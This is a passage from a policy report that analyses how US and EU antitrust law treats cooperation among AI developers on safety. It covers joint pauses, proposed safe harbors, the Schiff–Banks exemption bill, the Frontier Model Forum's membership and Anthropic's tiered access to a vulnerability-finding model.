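If the developers announce their pact, though, proving that it exists is no longer the main problem. The engineers didn't deny having a rule against bidding, and developers who had publicly called for a pause could hardly deny agreeing to one. The pact's terms would hurt them more when the court chose which legal test to apply, because those terms set a binding limit on what competitors may produce.

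The difficulty also gives companies a bad incentive, because a lawyer could advise a developer to reduce its legal risk by making the commitment vaguer, dropping the penalties and putting less in writing. Each change would make the pause weaker and harder for outsiders to check, and make it look more like the informal understandings that secret cartels rely on.

Developers might decide that coordinating isn't worth the legal risk, even if they would win in court. Felstead points out that a company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, which could come even if the federal agencies don't sue.

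### How much is already lawful

Felstead thinks antitrust law allows most safety work. In his longer paper he writes that testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious concerns. If somebody sued, most of this cooperation would probably survive the rule of reason. He thinks legal uncertainty itself discourages companies from cooperating, so he wants clearer rules and perhaps a safe harbor.

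The strict view applies mainly to pauses. Holland & Knight stress that the form of a pacing agreement matters, because a court would treat developers who promise to slow down together very differently from developers who fund safety research together while each sets its own schedule. They also note that companies can let independent evaluators work inside their offices without coordinating with competitors.

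The two views are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of agreement. But the legally safest kinds may also do the least good. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, which Felstead considers a weakness because testing before release could catch problems earlier. However, access to an unreleased model might also let a competitor infer product plans.

Cooperation that starts out lawful can become illegal without anyone acting in bad faith. Felstead imagines two developers agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford more safety research. In another of his examples, one developer takes business customers and the other takes consumers, to avoid duplicating work. A court could hold either agreement illegal per se.

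The hard cases fall between a shared test and a shared pause. A cap on the computing used to train a model restricts an input, but a court would probably see it as a limit on output because that is its purpose. A checkpoint that requires extra safety work once a model can break into computer systems is easier to defend, provided that each developer can do the work in its own way and continue as soon as it has finished. If every developer has to wait for the slowest one, the checkpoint is effectively a shared pause.

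No American court has decided whether the per se rule covers an agreement to slow research on products that don't exist yet. A court could have decided a similar question in the smog case, but the carmakers settled. Nor has a court decided whether a small chance of an enormous disaster should be treated differently from an unsafe bridge, or whether developers who sign separate contracts with one auditor have agreed with each other. A judge could dismiss the subscribers' lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, for lack of an agreement without reaching any of these questions.

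## What would an antitrust safe harbor for AI safety protect, and on what conditions?

Developers who don't want to wait for a court to answer these questions can ask Congress or the antitrust agencies for protection. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached both about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Amodei publicly made a similar request in September for what Miller (2026) calls an antitrust waiver. Other proposals are much narrower, and some wouldn't need a statute. The proposals differ mainly in who could still sue.

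### Four kinds of protection

An exemption is a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust liability. Developers that keep to its terms have a complete defense against anyone who sues them under the laws it covers. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own state's antitrust law, so an exemption fully protects developers only if it also covers state law.

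Congress can also leave the conduct open to challenge but reduce the damages. Suppose a court finds that a joint testing programme illegally cost customers $100 million. Private plaintiffs could normally recover $300 million, but only $100 million under a statute that limits them to actual damages.

The Justice Department and the FTC publish guidance on how they intend to enforce the law. This guidance may contain safe harbors, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, the states or the courts, and the agencies can withdraw it. Judges may still find it persuasive, as Mondaq points out.

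A business review letter applies only to the company that asks for it. The company describes a plan, and the Justice Department replies that it doesn't presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead cites a court decision holding that a present intention not to act doesn't give immunity from a later lawsuit. The FTC issues advisory opinions through a similar procedure.

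| Protection | Federal agencies | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Lose if the conduct meets its terms | Lose under federal law, and under state law if the exemption reaches it | Same as for states |
| Reduced damages | Can still ask a court to stop the conduct | Can sue, for actual damages only | Can sue, for actual damages only |
| Guidance | Usually follow it, but can change it | Free to ignore it | Free to ignore it |
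| Business review letter | Justice Department states its present intention | Free to ignore it | Free to ignore it |

The subscribers who sued four developers in September are private plaintiffs, so neither guidance nor a friendly letter would have stopped them from filing.

### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the main example of a safe harbor that reduces damages. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to encourage joint research, and later extended it to joint production and to bodies that write technical standards. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, even when the plaintiff sues under a state antitrust law. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC, they owe only actual damages if they lose, and they may recover their legal fees if they win.

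The act covers research, experiments, product testing and exchanges of research data. Felstead thinks it would probably protect developers that jointly design red-teaming tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The act excludes agreements to divide a market, agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, and exchanges of prices, costs and sales figures that the venture doesn't need. Felstead thinks a joint pause falls outside the act because it restricts supply.

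The guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment also applies only to companies making or performing a contract. That is a problem for a researcher who discovers a danger and wants to warn a competitor the next day. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that formal contracts often don't suit work that moves so fast.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a cybersecurity policy statement, a form of guidance, to reassure companies that wanted to warn one another about hackers. It covers technical information, such as malware signatures and defenses, but not competitively sensitive information, and that limit is its main safeguard. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that the statement is too narrow for AI, where companies also need to discuss jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other flaws in the models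 themselves. Mondaq adds that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates.

Some companies were still nervous after the 2014 statement because it didn't protect them from private plaintiffs. Twenty months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another, to prevent, investigate or limit a cybersecurity threat. Just Security suggests that the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but that it made the law far clearer.

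In February 2026, Congress renewed the 2015 exemption only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies that share threat data after September 30 are covered only if Congress has renewed it again. Roll Call reports that political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal. A draft House bill on AI would extend the exemption through fiscal 2035.

Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government starts the process. The president can consult industry representatives and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't serve the purpose. Participants then have a legal defence if someone sues them over what they did to develop or carry out the agreement, but not over anything outside it. Felstead mentions section 708 only as a subject for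 future work. Of these four models, though, section 708 looks the most likely to cover a pause without a new statute, if a president decided that a pause served the national defence.

### The withdrawn guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

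Four leading AI developers would almost certainly have had too large a combined market share for the 20% zone. They might have qualified for the research zone, because the R Street Institute found many other companies close behind the leaders. A joint pause would still have had difficulty qualifying for either, since the 20% zone did not protect agreements that were illegal per se and the research zone was meant for companies doing research together.

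The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI. The agencies also thought the safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. FTC commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented. Holyoak warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". Ferguson now chairs the FTC.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. In July they were still working on it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November antitrust experts told the Chamber that guidance on AI safety would be useful, which suggests no replacement had appeared.

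### What the proposals would protect

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, submitted one of the most detailed proposals to the inquiry. It wants the agencies to restore the 20% safe harbor and add one for joint research, set at 25% as in EU rules. If a venture's success pushes its members over the limit, they would keep their protection for two more years.

Market-share limits suit ordinary research better than frontier safety. A pause among developers with 20% of the market would do little to reduce the danger, because the rest could continue. Developers with 80% might make a pause work, but they would be far over the limit. ICLE would also keep the old rule that agreements illegal per se get no protection.

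For shared data, ICLE proposes conditions instead of a market-share limit. An independent third party would run the arrangement, the data would be aggregated or anonymous and exclude current prices and business plans, and other companies could get access on equal terms. These conditions make sense for training data, but they would be hard to meet for an urgent warning that one developer's unreleased model had failed a biological weapons test, because the warning is neither aggregated nor anonymous and reveals something about product plans. ICLE's separate safe harbor for cybersecurity threats might cover part of the warning if it included only technical details.

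In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the US Department*, Alden Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, argues for judging a collaboration by what it does. He proposes safe harbors for joint research, infrastructure such as data centres, technical and safety standards, and sharing information about privacy tools. Companies would lose their protection if they agreed on output or prices, exchanged sensitive information they didn't need, or kept others out without a technical or investment-based reason, the condition that would help newcomers most.

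The Competitive Enterprise Institute endorses Abbott's limits and wants the safe harbor to cover AI safety broadly, including hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact). Customers would probably gain if developers shared methods for reducing hallucinations. But if developers agreed on how accurate their models should be, they might aim lower than each would on its own, as the companies in Schinkel and Spiegel's model do.

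Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) asks for safe harbors for joint testing, open standards and sharing information about misuse. The venture capital firm doesn't want the largest developers to have this protection and would deny it to companies with market power in highly concentrated industries. It invests in start-ups, which would be protected.

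The firm suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Five companies with 20% each score 2,000, and six companies of equal size score about 1,667. The agencies' merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so adding a sixth equal company could bring the market below that threshold.

The firm's proposal might leave joint safety tests without a safe harbor when they are run by leading developers, whose models are the most likely to be dangerous. The firm points out that those developers could still defend themselves under the rule of reason. That may be enough for a shared test, since Felstead thinks most such work would survive rule-of-reason review. That defense would be less useful for a pause, partly because the firm wants exchanges of plans for output and innovation to remain "highly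 suspect".

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress amend the 1984 research law to let companies agree on pauses and other output restrictions that have a demonstrable link to reducing risk. The restrictions would take effect in response to specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Customers could still challenge a pause that met these conditions, but courts would judge it under the rule of reason and damages would be lower. Because the rule of reason counts only benefits to competition, the developers might still lose unless Congress also told judges to consider safety.

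The boldest proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would exempt both information sharing and coordinated delays from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version the same day, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

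| Proposal | Form | What it would protect | Main conditions | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felstead | Amended research law, new exemption for sharing, agency guidance | Joint research, threat information, some pauses | For pauses: specific trigger, transparency, time limit, review | Rule of reason and lower damages |
| ICLE | Guidance | Small collaborations, shared data, cyber threats | 20% share, or 25% for research; independent administrator for data | No |
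| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Guidance | AI safety and security work | Abbott's limits | No |
| Abbott | Guidance | Research, infrastructure, standards, privacy tools | No agreements on price or output, no unjustified exclusion | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Guidance | Testing, open standards, misuse information | No market power in a concentrated industry | No |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Exemption | Threat information, coordinated delays | Good faith, exclusive safety purpose, notice before a delay | Exempt |

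### How the Schiff–Banks bill would work

The bill lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of these. The list covers most of what supporters of a pause worry about.

The sponsors promoted the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. White House officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. According to Just Security, a developer might hinder distillation by offering a powerful new model only to trusted partners for a while, but this would achieve little if a competitor released a comparable model that Chinese companies could copy instead. The developers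 would have to agree to delay wider release together, and a court could treat that agreement as an illegal limit on output.

Successive drafts of the exemption have protected more conduct. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, an advocacy group, drafted a version that protected only exchanges of information and assistance. Latta's version from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, also protected exchanges of information about coordinating a delay. A month later, the Schiff–Banks text let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit AI, which extended the protection to contracts that restrict output.

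In return, the bill puts the burden of proof on the developers. If customers sued over a joint pause, the developers would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct serving any other purpose. The customers wouldn't first have to find evidence of greed in the companies' emails.

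The exclusive-purpose rule could be harder to satisfy than it sounds. For example, a Chinese model distilled from an American one may be dangerous, but it is also a cheap competitor. If developers jointly limited access to their models to stop distillation, they would protect both the public and their own sales. To keep the exemption, they would have to convince a judge that protecting sales was hardly part of their purpose.

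Requiring developers to prove their defence would help outsiders by bringing the companies' motives and internal records into court. It would also give developers less certainty than the word "exemption" suggests, because they could face a long lawsuit before a judge accepted that defence.

Before starting a coordinated delay, the developers would also have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, but the department could sue to stop them if they failed to prove their defence, or if it could show that the delay was likely to make the listed risks worse overall.

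Once the developers proved a safety purpose, harm to customers or newcomers would not be a reason to stop the delay. The bill would therefore protect the delay in the earlier example, which reduced a real risk but left the public worse off.

The bill's other gaps matter more for exclusion than for collusion. Its ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts applies to the information-sharing exemption but not to coordinated delays. The bill also doesn't limit delays to the parties' own models, so developers and cloud companies could argue that the exemption for delays lets them jointly deny computing power to an outsider whose model they consider dangerous. A judge might reject that reading, and the outsider could still challenge their motives, but the bill would be clearer if it said that companies may restrict only themselves.

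The Justice Department would also have to keep the notices secret, so an outsider might not learn that developers had agreed to a delay, let alone why. Some secrecy makes sense, because a notice might describe a flaw that hackers could use, but the department could still publish the names of the parties and the date. The bill does not require developers to let others join an agreement, and it sets no end date for a delay.

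An article in Just Security concludes that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. It was written by people who helped develop the Law Reform Institute's earlier proposal, and the institute advised the sponsors of this bill. The article's argument is good on information sharing, where the bill requires recipients to control how they use what they learn and bans the most obvious abuses. It is weaker on delays, which carry the most risk to competition and have fewer explicit limits.

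### The officials' objections

Current and former antitrust officials have mostly opposed an exemption. FTC Chair Ferguson said in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both.

Ferguson is right that combining an exemption with regulation is dangerous, because the exemption would let leading developers stop competing with one another and the regulation could raise costs for anyone trying to compete with them. But honest developers might also want both, since a pause does little good if outsiders race ahead. Asking for both is therefore weak evidence of motive, and the details of each request are better evidence. Ferguson's objection is strongest against developers that want an exemption for themselves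 and a strict licensing system for everyone else.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, argued that existing laws already deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Developers would have less need for an agreement if those laws made each of them careful on its own. But many of the laws make a company pay for harm after it happens, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company that bears little of the damage releases its product too soon.

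Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that developers don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Felstead largely agrees about testing and incident reports, although he and Just Security argue that legal uncertainty still deters companies. They disagree with Kanter mainly about pauses. If developers can make their products safe separately, they don't need a joint pause, but that assumes competition doesn't put careful developers at a disadvantage.

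Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division in September, invited developers to discuss their concerns and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. His department was also considering guidance on AI safety. Just Security replies that business reviews often take months and that guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Guidance may not last either, because a new head of the division could take a different view. The president had already nominated Adam Candeub for the job, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

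These officials also ask how much safety work antitrust law prevents. Most of the evidence comes from people who want protection. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members "have not had a conversation about how to counter" distillation because of antitrust concerns. Andreessen Horowitz says that large companies have kept collaborating despite the uncertainty, but its example is Microsoft adopting a Google standard for connecting AI agents, which has little to do with safety. Just Security admits that competition and personal rivalries may also keep developers from cooperating.

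Woodward's offer gives developers a fairly easy way to produce better evidence. They could describe a specific project, such as testing each other's unreleased models, and ask the department for a business review. If the department approved and they still didn't go ahead, antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle. If it refused to say, their complaint about uncertainty would be much more convincing. Felstead suggests that fear of such a refusal may be one reason they hadn't asked.

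Some private lawyers also think developers have more options than the debate implies. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Holland & Knight is less optimistic about pacing agreements, which it says the existing statutory safe harbors only partly protect.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether developers that agree to slow down need special protection. It quoted seven unattributed answers, too few to represent the profession. The experts most often rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. One preferred direct government regulation of frontier AI, and another was open to either an exemption or guidance, fearing a slippery slope without either.

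The popular middle position may not protect a pause whose only benefit is safety, a problem one expert came close to identifying. The expert objected to letting agencies weigh harm to competition against safety, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it and agencies lack the expertise. If agencies can't weigh the two, they can't use guidance to approve such a pause. They could reassure developers that share warnings or test each other's models, and they could promise not to sue over a pause, but the developers' customers could still sue.

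## Does open membership separate a safety agreement from an exclusive club?

The Schiff–Banks bill would let developers coordinate a delay without admitting anyone else. Requiring them to admit any qualified rival would make exclusion harder but do little to prevent collusion, because a cartel trying to restrict output wants every rival to join.

A group can also be open in one way and closed in another. Suppose a testing body lets any AI company join for $5 million a year, which a small developer can't afford. If the fee drops to $5,000 but only the founders vote, the small developer can join but has no say in the test its competitors write. If everyone votes but the founders see the test six months early, only their models will be ready on the first day. An observer therefore has to ask who may join, on what criteria, who decides, who gets the results, who votes and who can appeal.

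### The EU's conditions

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a technical standard will generally not restrict competition if all competitors in the affected markets can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Competitors must also be able to join the preparatory work, and the rules for allocating votes must be objective. An agreement that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but its members have to work out whether it harms competition.

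The Commission accepts that a closed group can be harmless when several standards are competing, or when the group might never have agreed on a standard if everyone had taken part. A group may also keep its membership small for a while to work quickly, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones.

In 1986 the Commission reviewed X/Open, a group of computer companies that published its standards but restricted its membership. Non-members couldn't influence the standards, missed the know-how that members gained while developing them, and couldn't start using a standard until the group had adopted it. The Commission decided that this restricted competition but still granted an exemption, largely because the group was willing to release its results as quickly as possible.

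The guidelines list six conditions for sustainability agreements, such as agreements to give farm animals more space. The Commission considers an agreement that meets all six unlikely to appreciably harm competition.

| Condition | Harm it mainly guards against |
|---|---|
| The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can help choose the standard | Exclusion |
| Companies that stay out have no direct or indirect obligation to comply | Exclusion |
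| Members may be bound by the standard but remain free to exceed it | Collusion |
| Members exchange only the competitively sensitive information that the standard requires | Collusion |
| Everyone has equal access to the standard and its label, including companies that adopt it later | Exclusion |
| Prices don't rise and quality doesn't fall significantly, or the members hold no more than 20% of any affected market | Collusion |

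The Commission doesn't sort each condition this way, but it explains them in similar terms. Only half of the conditions are about openness, so the German carmakers could have invited every manufacturer in Europe to join their agreement on small tanks and still have failed the condition about exceeding the standard.

The guidelines also exclude any agreement that limits its members' output of the products concerned. A pacing agreement would therefore need its own assessment, however many developers could join. AI safety may not count as a sustainability goal anyway, since the Commission's examples are things like plastics, coal and animal welfare.

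### The US definition

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has a similar list, which it uses for a different purpose. OMB's *Circular No. A-119*, as revised in 2016, tells federal agencies to prefer standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies over standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be illegal or impractical. To qualify, a body needs five attributes:

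- Openness: interested parties can participate on a non-discriminatory basis.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings and leaves enough time to review drafts.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: members generally agree, though not necessarily unanimously.

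Openness without balance can backfire. The steel companies in *Allied Tube* could pack the vote because the association was easy to join.

Balance is also the attribute that matters most for preventing collusion. A body could admit every AI developer and still leave out everyone who would be harmed by a delay. If hospitals, software companies and consumer groups had enough votes, developers would find it much harder to agree on a limit that mainly protected their profits. OMB also tells agencies to look at fees and other barriers that could keep out small companies, public interest groups and the general public.

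The circular governs how agencies choose standards and doesn't give anyone immunity from antitrust law. Antitrust law also doesn't require everything on the list. The lack of a hearing didn't decide *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, so a missing appeals process is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove a violation.

### Why a cartel wants everyone inside

Suppose five identical companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each picks its output in response to the others, and the price is 100 minus their total output. With no agreement, each earns about 278. The table shows what each member of an agreement earns if the members jointly restrict their output, and what each earns if they shut out the other companies but keep competing among themselves.

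| Members | Profit each from restricting output | Profit each from shutting out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 208 | 625 |
| 4 of 5 | 278 | 400 |
| 5 of 5 | 500 | 278 |

If three of the five companies restrict output, they earn less than before, because the other two expand and take their customers. If four do, they earn the same as before, while the fifth company's profit quadruples to about 1,111. Members gain only when all five join. By contrast, companies that want to exclude rivals prefer a small club, because each member earns more when there are fewer of them, and nobody is left to exclude once everyone has joined.

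The model probably exaggerates how easily outsiders can expand. An AI developer that is short of chips can't double its output when the leaders slow down, so four real developers might profit from a cartel that ignored the smaller ones. But the model is right that a cartel has reason to include its rivals. Leaders who invite all their rivals to join a pause probably aren't trying to exclude them, though they may still be colluding. An honest pause needs full membership just as much as a cartel does.

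How members treat a company that declines to join is better evidence of an agreement's purpose than whether membership is open. Even members of a pause sincerely meant for safety might pressure a company that stays out, especially one whose models are close to the safety limit. If they put the same pressure on a company whose models are years behind, they need a better explanation.

### The Frontier Model Forum

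Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list hadn't grown since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The only major frontier developer outside the Forum was Elon Musk's xAI. Its absence is evidence of exclusion only if it tried to join.

In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed criteria for capability, safety and commitment. A member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum says this definition is deliberately broad, and it does seem generous. If Mozilla is right that open-weight developers are about four months behind the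 leaders, their best models should easily beat any that has been widely deployed for a year.

The safety criteria are stricter. A company must show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and that it supports outside research and evaluation. It must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society. That is a reasonable requirement for a safety group, but a careful developer that considers the danger exaggerated couldn't join without changing its public position. So when the members all agree that something is dangerous, their agreement may partly reflect how the Forum selected them.

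Members must also support the Forum financially for at least three years. The membership page doesn't give an amount. Most fees would be trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but they might matter to a start-up.

The Forum does worse on who decides and who votes. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. An applicant is in effect asking its competitors to let it in, and the membership page lists an email address for enquiries but no appeal process. The board has no seats for customers or public interest groups, so it would fall well short of balance as OMB describes it.

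All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its 2025 agreement on sharing information about threats, and their own experts and lawyers helped define its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum makes some of its work public, such as a method that members' security experts developed for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Outsiders are therefore in roughly the position of X/Open's non-members, since they can use the finished method but had no vote on it.

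The exclusion charge against the Forum is currently weak, because a developer can train and sell models without joining. It would be much stronger if governments or large customers required tests that the Forum wrote. The Forum could make itself easier to judge by publishing how many companies have applied and why it rejected any of them. It could also show that members warn non-members about shared flaws, such as a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, since withholding such a warning doesn't improve safety.

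### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem in April 2026. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

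Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before similar models became common.

Access was limited for security reasons, because a model that finds flaws for a software owner to fix will also find them for an attacker. If everyone had got access on the same day, attackers would have been racing the people writing the fixes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the slow part of the work.

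Madhavi Singh set out the antitrust case against the project in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. She argues that some of the world's most powerful companies were sharing technical data in a private circle, which could align their behavior in the market. The partners could also make their products safer before anyone else. Google could secure its browser before smaller browser makers could, and CrowdStrike had access that smaller security companies lacked. She adds that outsiders could not tell how Anthropic had chosen the members, and that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not among them.

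Singh also suspects that the danger may be partly marketing. Years earlier, OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it had warned of didn't appear after it released the model. The evidence of danger is stronger for Mythos, however. Anthropic says that the maintainers of OpenBSD and other widely used software have patched flaws the model found, which they would have had no reason to do if the flaws weren't real.

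The head start is Singh's best point, and it is much the same as the Commission's complaint about X/Open. Anthropic subsidized that head start with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Her claim that the project might be an illegal group boycott is weaker. By its own account, Anthropic decided to hold back its own model, and a company that chooses its customers alone isn't a cartel. Proving a boycott would require evidence that the partners agreed to keep others out, and Anthropic's two announcements mention no such agreement. However, according to the announcements, Anthropic expanded the project after "close collaboration" with its partners and others, so it would matter a great deal whether those partners had advised it on admitting their competitors.

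Outsiders also had an alternative, because OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a version of its own model with fewer guardrails, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). When two clubs compete for members, neither can easily use membership to control a market. But Axios also notes that selective access lets both companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly, and that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. If applicants have to lobby, the admission criteria probably aren't clear enough.

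In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It now explained that it had chosen them because a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with limited access, but it also favours large companies. A new browser with a million users would fail the test even if its makers were trustworthy. Security justifies keeping the model from people who might misuse it, but doesn't by itself explain why a harmless small company should wait longer than a harmless large one. Anthropic could fairly say that it had to start somewhere.

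It was also unclear whether the partners were free to warn others. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no organization should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, as Tech Brew reported, and Anthropic loosened its rules. Restricting publication of the details of an unfixed flaw protects everyone who uses the software, but stopping partners from telling another company that it has the flaw mostly leaves that company exposed.

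### Tiers, published criteria and gatekeepers

Because dangerous information can't go to everyone, a fair test of openness can be whether access depends on the danger of granting it or on whom the applicant competes with. On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single list of Glasswing members with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Main use | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
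|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, checking and fixing flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks to test defences | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

Tiers address much of Singh's complaint about the head start. The small browser maker that had to wait in April could apply for Defense Access in October and hope for an answer in two days. It would still have lost six months, which may be a long time for a company selling security tools.

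The published criteria are also more open to newcomers than they could have been. A security testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers, and can provide a client reference or redacted report. Yandle's theory would lead us to expect an incumbent not to offer this second route, because it lets a newcomer prove the same thing at lower cost.

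Outsiders can now also check whether Anthropic follows its own rules. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, the highest tier. A new applicant has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, and operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. If existing members don't have to meet the same test, they have the kind of grandfather clause that Yandle found in pollution rules.

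Publishing membership criteria doesn't remove a conflict of interest in the company that applies them. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, and other companies need its separate approval to sell competing products built on the same models. *AI Neutrality* (2026) raises the same concern about programming tools, because Anthropic supplies models to companies whose coding assistants compete with its own. Anthropic currently approves only security products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. There is a good security reason for that limit, and an observer could test it by checking whether Anthropic's own products are treated the same way when they offer the same capabilities.

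Applicants that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, which helps if they have new evidence but not if they think the decision was biased. The program's page describes no appeal to anyone else. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access, the most sensitive tier, but Anthropic judges applications for the lower tiers by itself.

An independent gatekeeper would remove the conflict of interest. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and the public sector, might be the right place for this work in the medium term. Singh proposes a quicker check, a business review letter from the Justice Department that could cover how long exclusive access lasts and what partners may use the model for. The department expedited such letters for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Commission warns, however,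 that giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance may restrict competition, though it can accept this for a limited time.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a more powerful gatekeeper for frontier AI as a whole, modeled on FINRA, the organization every American brokerage firm must join to trade securities. Congress would require all AI companies above certain thresholds to join a similar body, and Thomas would give that role to the Frontier Model Forum. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a government agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. In finance, a firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then to a federal court.

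Under this plan the law would decide who belonged, so developers couldn't shut out a competitor. But the plan would also bring in every rival, which is what the members of a cartel most want. Thomas acknowledges that financial self-regulation has had scandals, including one over "odd eighths" in 1994. Researchers had noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. All the dealers had to belong to the industry's self-regulatory body, but that hadn't prevented the practice. Regulators responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats reserved for the public.

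## What do transparency, outside checks and sunset clauses prove?

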